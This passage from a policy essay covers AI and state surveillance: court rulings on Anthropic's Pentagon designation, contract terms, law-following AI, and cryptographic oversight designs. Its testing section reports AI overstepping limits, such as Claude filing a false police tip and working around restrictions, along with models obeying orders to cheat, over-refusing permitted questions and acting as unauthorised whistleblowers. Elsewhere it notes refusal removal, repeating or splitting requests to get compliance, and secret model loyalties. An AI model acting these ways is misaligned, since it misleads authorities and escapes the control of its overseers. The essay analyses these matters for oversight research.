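The second case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

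Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, rejected the retaliation claim. He pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon gave it contracts, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term, according to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Lin had read the same events differently, noting that Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years without trouble and that Hegseth threatened the designation only after the dispute reached the newspapers.

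The 2018 law defines supply chain risk more broadly than the law in Lin's case. It includes the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, so the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), she thought Congress had meant hostile and deceptive acts, and that the majority's reading covered any contractor willing to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court.

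The majority's reasoning could also apply to refusals by the model. Anthropic had argued that it has no "kill switch", and the judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version. If forbidding surveillance in a contract can make a supplier a security risk, training a model to refuse surveillance probably can too.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would agree to the rehearing in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* Both rulings stand until the court decides. Other federal agencies may use Claude, but the 2018 law keeps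 it out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

### What "lawful" leaves open

Other suppliers accepted the Pentagon's condition. The eight companies that signed agreements in May 2026 agreed to "lawful operational use".

That phrase adds very little to what the law already prohibits, and the government's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful. They consider it lawful to buy Americans' location and browsing records without a warrant. An agency could therefore buy records on everyone in Ohio, have a model build a profile of each person, and stay within its contract. The lawyers' interpretation may also be secret, as it was with Section 215.

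OpenAI tried to get more than this. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, it announced its own Pentagon deal and published some of the wording, which at first ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. After criticism, OpenAI announced in early March that the contract would say the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon accepted that this covered deliberate tracking with commercially acquired data. OpenAI said that defence intelligence agencies such as the NSA could not use its models unless the contract was changed again.

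The table compares how the three sets of terms would probably apply. No court has interpreted any of them.

| Task | Anthropic's earlier limit | OpenAI's published wording | "Lawful operational use" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all email in Ohio with no legal authority | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Profile everyone in Ohio from purchased records | Prohibited | Prohibited if deliberate | Allowed, if government lawyers consider the purchase lawful |
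| Read foreigners' messages, including the pharmacist's emails to her cousin | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed |

OpenAI's wording on purchased data improves on "lawful". However, it depends on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", and agencies describe their collection of Americans' messages under Section 702 as incidental. The restriction also begins with "consistent with applicable laws", so the Pentagon could argue that it forbids only what the law already forbids.

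In a memo to his staff, Amodei called the protections that OpenAI had reportedly agreed to "safety theater". But he was a competitor who had just lost the customer, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its own limit either. OpenAI said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety software and involve engineers with security clearances. If it does, it may have a better chance of noticing misuse than Anthropic had. But outsiders have not seen the full contract, and a company that noticed a breach would still have to confront a customer that has already punished one supplier.

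### Law-following AI

Suppose no company objects. The model could still refuse, if somebody had trained it to.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three other legal scholars propose that in high-stakes settings, especially government, AI agents (AI systems that can carry out computer tasks by themselves) should refuse to break the law for the people they serve. The scholars contrast a law-following agent with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its user and obeys illegal orders.

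O'Keefe and his colleagues argue that because language models can read statutes and reason about them, programmers no longer need to translate each legal rule into code, as earlier scholars imagined they would. They would have the law impose duties directly on AI agents, starting with core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and an agent could have these duties without having rights.

Their main worry is that replacing officials with obedient software removes a check on power, because officials can refuse illegal orders. The Justice Department's leaders were ready to do so in 2004 over the warrantless surveillance programme.

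Among 1,000 analysts, at least one might well refuse an illegal order, but 1,000 copies of one model would tend to refuse or obey together because they have the same training. An official can also easily repeat a request that a model has refused. If a model refused a request nine times in ten, and each attempt were independent, 22 attempts would give the official a 90% chance of getting the model to comply at least once.

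A law-following model would have stopped some past abuses more easily than others. A model given the rules of the NSA's phone-records programme could have rejected the thousands of numbers that did not belong on the programme's alert list. But it would probably have assisted with the bulk collection, because the FISA Court had approved it. To refuse, the model would have had to put its own reading of a statute above a court's, which few people would want software to do.

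The proposal is therefore most useful against breaches of clear rules. It helps much less when the law is vague, when the government interprets it in secret, or when Congress has not forbidden something. *Law-Following AI* leaves many of these questions open. A model that obeyed every law could still profile the people of Ohio from purchased records, because that is legal, and a contract for lawful use allows it for the same reason.

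### How models behave in tests

Models have often obeyed dishonest orders more readily than people. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues had people and language models carry out someone else's instructions. In one task, the agent reported the results of die rolls, and higher numbers earned more money. When told to cheat as much as possible, the models obeyed more than 90% of the time and the people about 40%. In a second task, reporting income for tax, the figures were about 60% and 25%. Explicitly forbidding cheating made the models more honest, but an official who wanted an illegal search would be unlikely to include such a ban.

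Suppliers' models also differ widely in how often they refuse. *AgentHarm*, a set of tests that Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2024, gave AI agents openly malicious tasks such as fraud and harassment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about 85% of them and Mistral Large 2 about 1%. Newer models may do better, but with a gap that wide, a customer could choose a model that rarely refuses.

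None of these tasks involved spying for a government. An official could make surveillance look much more legitimate by mentioning a court order or a missing child. The official could also split the job into harmless-looking steps, as Li did, so that no single step gave the model a reason to refuse.

Models also refuse requests they should fulfill. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one of the 34 models tested refused 98.2% of questions written by American military veterans. An army that cannot get answers about weapons has good reason to want refusals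 removed, but whoever removes them may also remove the refusals that protect citizens.

A few experiments have tested whether models go beyond refusal and report wrongdoing. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that the model sometimes contacted the authorities on its own. In one test, Claude worked for a fictional drug company, with access to email and instructions to act boldly. It found evidence of faked clinical trial data and wrote to regulators.

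Kushal Agrawal and colleagues tested this more systematically in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025). They gave models ordinary work involving staged misconduct and counted how often a model reported the misconduct to an outsider without being told to. The rate varied widely between model families. It rose when the instructions encouraged the model to act morally, and fell when the task was more complex or when the model had more tools and a detailed workflow to follow. An agency's model would probably work under conditions like those that lowered the rate, with a narrow task and a fixed procedure.

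Reporting also requires good judgement. Anthropic ran similar tests in October 2025 with Petri, a tool that uses one AI to probe another. Some models tried to report organisations for conduct that the test described as harmless, such as putting clean water into the ocean.

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little harm, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable", Fortune reported. Anthropic disclosed the case in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other unintended actions by Claude on real websites. In most of them, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

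The false tip shows that a model with internet access can send the police something untrue and that its maker may not notice for weeks. It is weak evidence of how often a model would wrongly accuse an agency, because it was not an attempt to expose an abuse. But even a low error rate would produce many false reports. Suppose a model carried out ten million tasks a year for an agency, 100 of them illegal. If it reported 90% of the illegal tasks and wrongly reported one in 10,000 of the others, it would make 90 correct reports and about 1,000 false ones. An inspector general with enough staff might welcome all of them, but a newspaper or a foreign government could do a lot of damage with the false ones.

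Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. The company notes that illegitimate seizures of power have needed many people's cooperation, and it wants Claude's refusal to help to serve as a comparable check. But for now, it also tells Claude to basically rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. Under these rules, Claude could refuse to search for an opposition politician's supporters, but it would not tell a journalist that someone had asked.

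### Who should decide what the model refuses?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions, which he said belonged to the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made the argument more calmly for the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned research group. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

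This is partly right. Nobody elected Amodei, and voters cannot remove him. A company that can refuse to help with mass surveillance can also refuse to help an elected government with a programme that most voters want. People who were pleased by Anthropic's refusal might feel differently if a supplier withheld its model from a government they had voted for.

However, Congress has never voted to let the Pentagon profile Americans with AI, so Anthropic was not overriding a legislative decision. The company declined to sell a service and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Voters and legislators also learned from the dispute what terms the Pentagon wanted in its contracts, which they might not have found out otherwise.

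Whether a refusal amounts to a veto depends largely on how easily the government can replace the supplier. Hegseth told Amodei that he had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. If suppliers are that easy to replace, one that refuses does not usurp anyone's authority, but it protects very few people.

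A company with a much better model has more influence. In April 2026, weeks after Trump's order, news reports said that the NSA had begun using Mythos, a new Anthropic model with unusual cyber abilities. Such an advantage may not last. An agency can also download an open-weight model, which anybody can run on their own computers, and no company can then block the agency from using it. The best open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones.

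An agency that runs its own copy of a model can also remove most of the model's refusals. The researchers who tested military models did this to one based on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. The share of questions it answered rose by 66.5 percentage points, while its performance on other military tasks fell by an average of about 2%.

A government could also order a model built to suit it. The report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them personally. It also warns of secret loyalties, which a developer could train into a model without the customer's knowledge. The Pentagon raised a similar fear in court, saying that Anthropic might secretly alter a future Claude to reflect the company's own moral and political judgements. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic planned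 to do so. The government also conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, so the same fear applies to every other supplier.

Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models, and the company says some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. An intelligence agency could therefore be using a version of Claude with less strict principles than the one most people use. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it for military systems, so a model that would refuse orders to carry out illegal surveillance would first have to pass tests run by the department that might give those orders.

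## Which controls could be built into the system?

An agency can replace a supplier or a model that refuses to help it, but it would have more trouble getting around a system that prevents it from opening the data by itself. Most legal limits, including the warrant rule in the Government Surveillance Reform Act, restrict what officials may read but leave them able to read everything. Cryptographers have designed systems that would remove some of that ability, and a few have built and timed prototypes.

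### Sealing the data

Phone companies could be required to encrypt their records before handing them over, so that reading a record took three keys, held by the agency, a court and a watchdog. The agency could store the records but not read them until the other two applied their keys. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) reports tests of software that works on this principle and suggests three key-holders, to match the three branches of government.

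Split keys would have made it much harder for the NSA to run its improper alert list against Americans' phone records. The court's own computer would have taken part in every comparison, so the judges would not have had to rely on the NSA's description. But split keys would have done little about MI5's mishandled data, because they do not control who copies a record once officials have opened it.

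Requiring more keys blocks more improper requests but also delays more urgent, proper ones. Suppose the court and the watchdog each hold a key, and each independently approves one in ten improper requests and is unreachable 5% of the time. If the agency needs both keys, 1% of improper requests succeed, but about 10% of urgent, proper requests have to wait. If either key is enough, 19% of improper requests succeed, but only 0.25% of urgent, proper ones have to wait.

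If agencies needed a watchdog's key to open data, empty seats on the watchdog could also halt their access. When the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) lost its quorum, the agencies carried on with less scrutiny. If they had needed its key, they would have had to stop opening data. The president would then have had a reason to fill the seats, though he could still have chosen people who would approve everything.

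### Matching without seeing the rest

The FBI once investigated a series of bank robberies by collecting records of about 150,000 phone users who had been near three banks when the robberies happened. One phone appeared in all three sets, and its owner turned out to be one of the robbers. The FBI also got the numbers of everyone else. Segal and colleagues show how it could have found the robber without seeing them:

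1. The stored phone numbers are under a layer of encryption for each key-holder. The encryption includes a random element, so the same number looks different each time and nobody can compare entries.
2. Each key-holder in turn removes its own layer and adds a temporary one that has no random element.
3. Identical numbers now look identical, though nobody can read them, and the key-holders pick out those that appear in every set.
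4. The key-holders remove the temporary layers from the matches only. If there are far more matches than expected, any one of them can delete its temporary key, and nothing opens.

To add the temporary layer, each key-holder raises a number to a secret power and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime. The key-holders can do this in any order, because (*x*ᵃ)ᵇ = (*x*ᵇ)ᵃ. In a small example with the prime 23 and secret powers 3 and 7, applying 3 first turns the number 5 into 10 and then 14, while applying 7 first turns it into 17 and then 14.

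One of the sets could be a list that a judge has approved, so the agency would learn only which people on the list appear in the other records. With 150,000 encrypted entries, matching took 10.5 minutes. The researchers also built a version of contact chaining and tried it on data from 1.6 million users of a Slovak social network. One search produced 27,338 encrypted contacts in under two minutes. The search can skip the contacts of very well-connected numbers, so that people don't come under suspicion for ordering from the same pizza place as a suspect.

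The design assumes that everyone follows the procedure. Segal and colleagues leave open how to stop a rogue agent who alters a phone company's data to incriminate someone. The design also compares exact identifiers, such as phone numbers, whereas a language model has to process the message itself to flag "Don't ring the house". Cryptographers can run some calculations on encrypted text, but running a large model on everyone's encrypted messages would take far more computing power than running it on plain text. Split keys are therefore better at protecting an AI detector's output than the messages it processes.

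Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues, who include Ben Garfinkel, offer a way to find such gaps in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). They define structured transparency as letting people use information for an agreed purpose without making it available for others. They divide the problem into five parts, which would apply to a detector roughly as follows:

| Part | What it would mean for a detector |
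|---|---|
| Input privacy | Officials cannot read the messages it processes |
| Output privacy | Its alerts do not reveal more about people than officials need |
| Input verification | Officials can tell that the messages are genuine |
| Output verification | Outsiders can tell that the agreed software produced the alerts |
| Flow governance | No single party can change who receives what |

The matching protocol does well on input privacy and flow governance but offers little input verification, so altered data could incriminate someone. The framework is a checklist for designers, and a system that reads a country's messages while meeting all five parts at once is still a proposal.

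### Checking secret orders from outside

American judges keep many orders for people's data secret during an investigation, and often forget to unseal them afterwards. Google received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement in 2016, covering 57,392 accounts, and the public knows this only because Google chose to publish it. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, proposed a public cover sheet for each secret order. Frankle, Park and colleagues designed a cryptographic version in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018).

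When a judge signs an order, she also posts a "commitment" to a public ledger that nobody can edit. The commitment hides the order but prevents her from later swapping in a different one. One standard method turns the order into a number *m*, picks a random number *r*, and publishes *gᵐhʳ*, where *g* and *h* are fixed public numbers and the arithmetic again uses remainders. Every possible order fits the published result for some value of *r*, so the result does not reveal which order she signed. To swap in another order, the judge would have to find the value of *r* that fits it, which requires solving a hard mathematical problem. Someone who learned to solve it could substitute a false order, but the published result still would not reveal the real one.

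The agency then posts a cryptographic commitment to its request, with a "zero-knowledge" proof that the request matches a judge's order. Anyone can check the proof without learning whose account it concerns. This check could have exposed a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who had forged judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. No judge would have posted a matching order, so the prosecutor could not have produced a valid proof. Judges can also compute national totals together without showing each other their own figures.

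The system would be less useful against secret interpretations of the law. Goldwasser and Park proposed cryptographic tools for that problem in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*. A proof made with such tools might have shown that the NSA's collection of phone records was consistent with the FISA Court's orders, but citizens would still not have known that "relevant" meant nearly everyone's records. A ledger also cannot force the release of a ruling. A cryptographic commitment to the court's March 2026 ruling could have included a publication date, but the public already knows that the ruling is late.

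Frankle and colleagues acknowledge a larger weakness, which is that an agency and a company can collude and post nothing to the ledger. The researchers rely on a judge to notice the missing entries when the evidence reaches court, but intelligence seldom does. Under this system, the telegraph companies in SHAMROCK could still have handed over copies of telegrams for thirty years without posting any entries.

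The prototype could handle the roughly 900 judges in the federal system. Smith hoped that court administrators would take up the idea "once this proof of concept becomes reality", according to MIT CSAIL (2018), the laboratory where the researchers worked. A similar ledger already works for websites, whose security certificates go into public logs. In 2015 Google used the logs to discover that the security company Symantec had issued certificates for Google's addresses without permission. The logs work because major browsers reject certificates that do not appear in them. The equivalent for surveillance would be for companies to refuse any request without a ledger entry, but this would not help when an agency taps cables directly.

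### From a flag to an open message

Suppose an agency combined all these designs, and its detector flagged the pharmacist's email to her cousin in Izmir.

| Step | What should happen | How an insider could cheat | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealing | Her provider encrypts the email under all three keys | Keep a readable copy from another source | An inspection of the agency's other systems |
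| Flag | A detector on an isolated computer reads the email and releases only a case number and a reason | Tell the detector to look for strike organisers | A test of the version actually running |
| Application | An agent gives the judge the reason and other evidence | Leave out that the cousin's firm ships toys | An adviser who can see the whole file |
| Order | The judge approves and posts a commitment | Use the order to open somebody else's email | The proof would fail |
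| Unsealing | The three key-holders open that one email | Photograph it, then look her up in purchased data | The other database's log, if it has one |

Cryptography detects the cheating at the fourth step but helps much less at the others. The isolated computer is the weakest point, because everyone's messages pass through it in readable form. Whoever controls its software decides what counts as suspicious, and the court sees only the cases the computer flags.

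The judge also needs time to consider each request. If the detector raised as many false alarms as the one in the earlier example, a clerk might have to apply the court's key every thirty seconds, and the key would add little protection.

### AI on the overseers' side

Overseers could use AI to check logs that are too long for them to read in full. Suppose an agency's log has 100,000 searches, five of them improper, and inspectors read a random 1%. They have about a 5% chance of seeing any of the five. A model that read every entry and flagged each improper search 80% of the time would almost certainly find at least one. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the proper searches, inspectors would have about 1,000 entries to check, which a small team could manage.

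The model could read only what the agency had logged, so it would have missed the FBI's unlogged filter. Inspectors would need a second record that the agency does not control. For example, if a cloud company's meter showed that a model had processed 500 million tokens in a week but the agency's log accounted for only ten million, inspectors would know that the log was incomplete. A cloud company that is also a defence contractor may be reluctant to volunteer that figure, so the law would have to require companies to disclose it.

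Inspectors could also plant test cases. Airport security has done this for years, using software that inserts pictures of guns and bombs into X-ray images of real bags and records whether screeners notice. Inspectors could add invented messages from union organisers to a detector's data to see whether it flags them. They could also plant records of fictitious people, which no analyst would have a good reason to open.

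If a detector flags none of 300 planted harmless messages, the inspector can be 95% confident that it would flag fewer than about 1% of messages like them. In the earlier example, the error rate had to be below 1 in 111,000 for half the alarms to be right. To show that by the same method, she would have to plant about 333,000 messages. A model could write that many, but they might not resemble what people send. The agency must also be unable to recognise the planted messages, or it could arrange for the detector to pass.

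*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes legal rules that would help overseers use such evidence. American agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". Caputo argues that the skills that make expert agencies effective have long made them hard for courts, Congress and the public to understand. AI might ease this problem by letting overseers query huge technical records cheaply. Under the proposal, agencies would keep a dossier on each model's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions, and go through a new legal process when an update amounts to changing a rule. Courts would then defer to agencies that had audited their AI properly, rather than to expertise in general.

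Caputo thinks current AI could support the basic version, though it would need testing in each field. His proposals are for administrative law in general, where people affected by a decision can often sue, but the pharmacist cannot sue over a flag she doesn't know about. Deferring to audits is also risky when the agency controls what the auditors see, as with the FBI's unlogged searches. The rule on updates could be especially useful for monitoring, since changing what a detector looks for may take only one line of instructions.

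Somebody would then have to tell legislators about the change. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a government notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising an offensive cyber weapon that can act without a human approving each attack. The committee could question the technical staff who reviewed the weapon, because it is harder for several people to keep up the same false story under questioning than to write a misleading summary. The researchers say they know of no direct test of this in secret oversight.

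They examined oversight bodies in six countries and found that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. The exception was the American intelligence committees, which could receive one only for operations under intelligence law. American military cyber operations go to other committees in quarterly briefings, although the Pentagon must report within 48 hours any raid to kill or capture a particular person. Britain's committee can generally examine a particular operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is over, and Australia's cannot review particular operations.

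The researchers prefer something closer to Canada's rule, under which a minister can stop a parliamentary committee from reviewing an ongoing operation but must give reasons and allow the review once the operation ends. Because the block can last as long as the operation, this rule would suit a cyber attack better than a detector, which may run for decades. A notice rule for monitoring would have to let the committee begin its review while the system is running. It would also have to apply to every new detector and every change of target, so that an agency could not avoid it by calling a change minor.

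### Scanning on people's own devices

In August 2021 Apple announced a system that used several of these ideas to detect child sexual abuse images, a purpose few people oppose. Before an iPhone uploaded a photo to Apple's storage service, it would compare a digital fingerprint of the photo with fingerprints of known abuse images. Apple could examine an account's matching photos only after about 30 matches, and an employee would check them before the company reported anyone.

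The threshold protected well against accidental errors. Apple assumed the software would wrongly match one photo in a million. Someone with 100,000 photos would have about a 10% chance of one false match, but if errors were independent, the chance of 30 would be far below one in a trillion. Deliberate errors were harder to rule out. Within two weeks, programmers had extracted an early version of the matching software from iPhones and produced different images with the same fingerprint.

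The list itself was a harder problem because its fingerprints were unreadable, so a user could not tell whether one came from an abuse image or a protest poster. Apple planned to include only fingerprints that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied, and to publish a code that let users confirm that every phone had the same list. Like a commitment on a ledger, this code would not have shown what was on the list.

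In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson and other security researchers argued that scanning on people's devices amounts to bulk interception. They saw no reliable technical way to limit it to one purpose. A government could demand that a company add other images to the list of images being searched for, and an update could replace the list with software that looks for new kinds of material. People would also lose control over what they keep on their devices, whereas ordinary interception reaches only what they send. Apple paused its scanning plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. It later said that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

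In 2020 Singapore's ministers said the government would use data from its TraceTogether app only to trace people exposed to covid-19. In January 2021 the government told parliament that the police could demand the data for criminal investigations, and had done so in a murder case. Parliament then limited such use to seven categories of serious crime. The system that Apple and Google offered to other countries prevented this kind of expansion better than the ministers' promise did, because no central authority could link a phone's random codes to the people its owner had met, so the police had no comparable record to demand.

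The European Union has debated similar questions since 2022, when the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse that would have included scanning encrypted messages. In November 2025 EU governments dropped the explicit obligation to scan all private messages, according to an article quoted in Tsai's *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (2025). An interim law adopted in July 2026 lets companies scan unencrypted messages until April 2028 but exempts apps with end-to-end encryption, such as WhatsApp and Signal (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026).

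The permanent law is still under negotiation. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community, describes a leaked German cable on how much companies should be able to look for:

| What a company would look for | What the software must do | Who supports voluntary scanning for it |
|---|---|---|
| Known abuse images | Compare fingerprints | All the governments whose positions the digest describes |
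| New abuse images | Judge what a picture shows | Most of those governments |
| Adults grooming children | Interpret a conversation | At least nine governments |

The European Parliament would allow searches only for known images, only of particular users, and only with advance approval. But according to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), the Council's presidency said in October that it had no mandate to accept Parliament's model of targeted orders for private messages.

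Supporters of scanning have a serious case. The digest cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection charity, which says that matching known images is effective, protects privacy and is already in use. That defence applies much better to the first row of the table than to the third. Software that looks for grooming has to interpret what people write, and officials could redirect it to other kinds of conversation more easily than they could repurpose a list of image fingerprints. All the proposals still concern only child abuse, even though many governments want a broader method.

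Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the rules on voluntary scanning. But a leak published on 1 December showed that Ireland, which holds the EU Council presidency, had proposed removing the explicit protection for these messages. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that the German Bar Association warned this could let companies scan messages on people's devices before encrypting them. Nearly 600 scientists have also urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning, according to Breyer (2026) in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. Negotiators were due to finish on 8 December, though it was far from certain that they would.

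### Who can inspect it and stop it

Apple's critics could take apart the software because it was already on phones they owned, and customers could buy another brand. The European Parliament can refuse to pass a law. A detector on a classified network has no such outside check unless a statute creates one, by giving an inspector access to the version actually running and a key that the agency needs to decrypt data. The inspector would have to be able to check the software again after every change, because the agency's engineers can update it at any time. If the government can replace her with someone who approves every request, the agency will be able to open whatever it likes, even though the encryption still works as designed.
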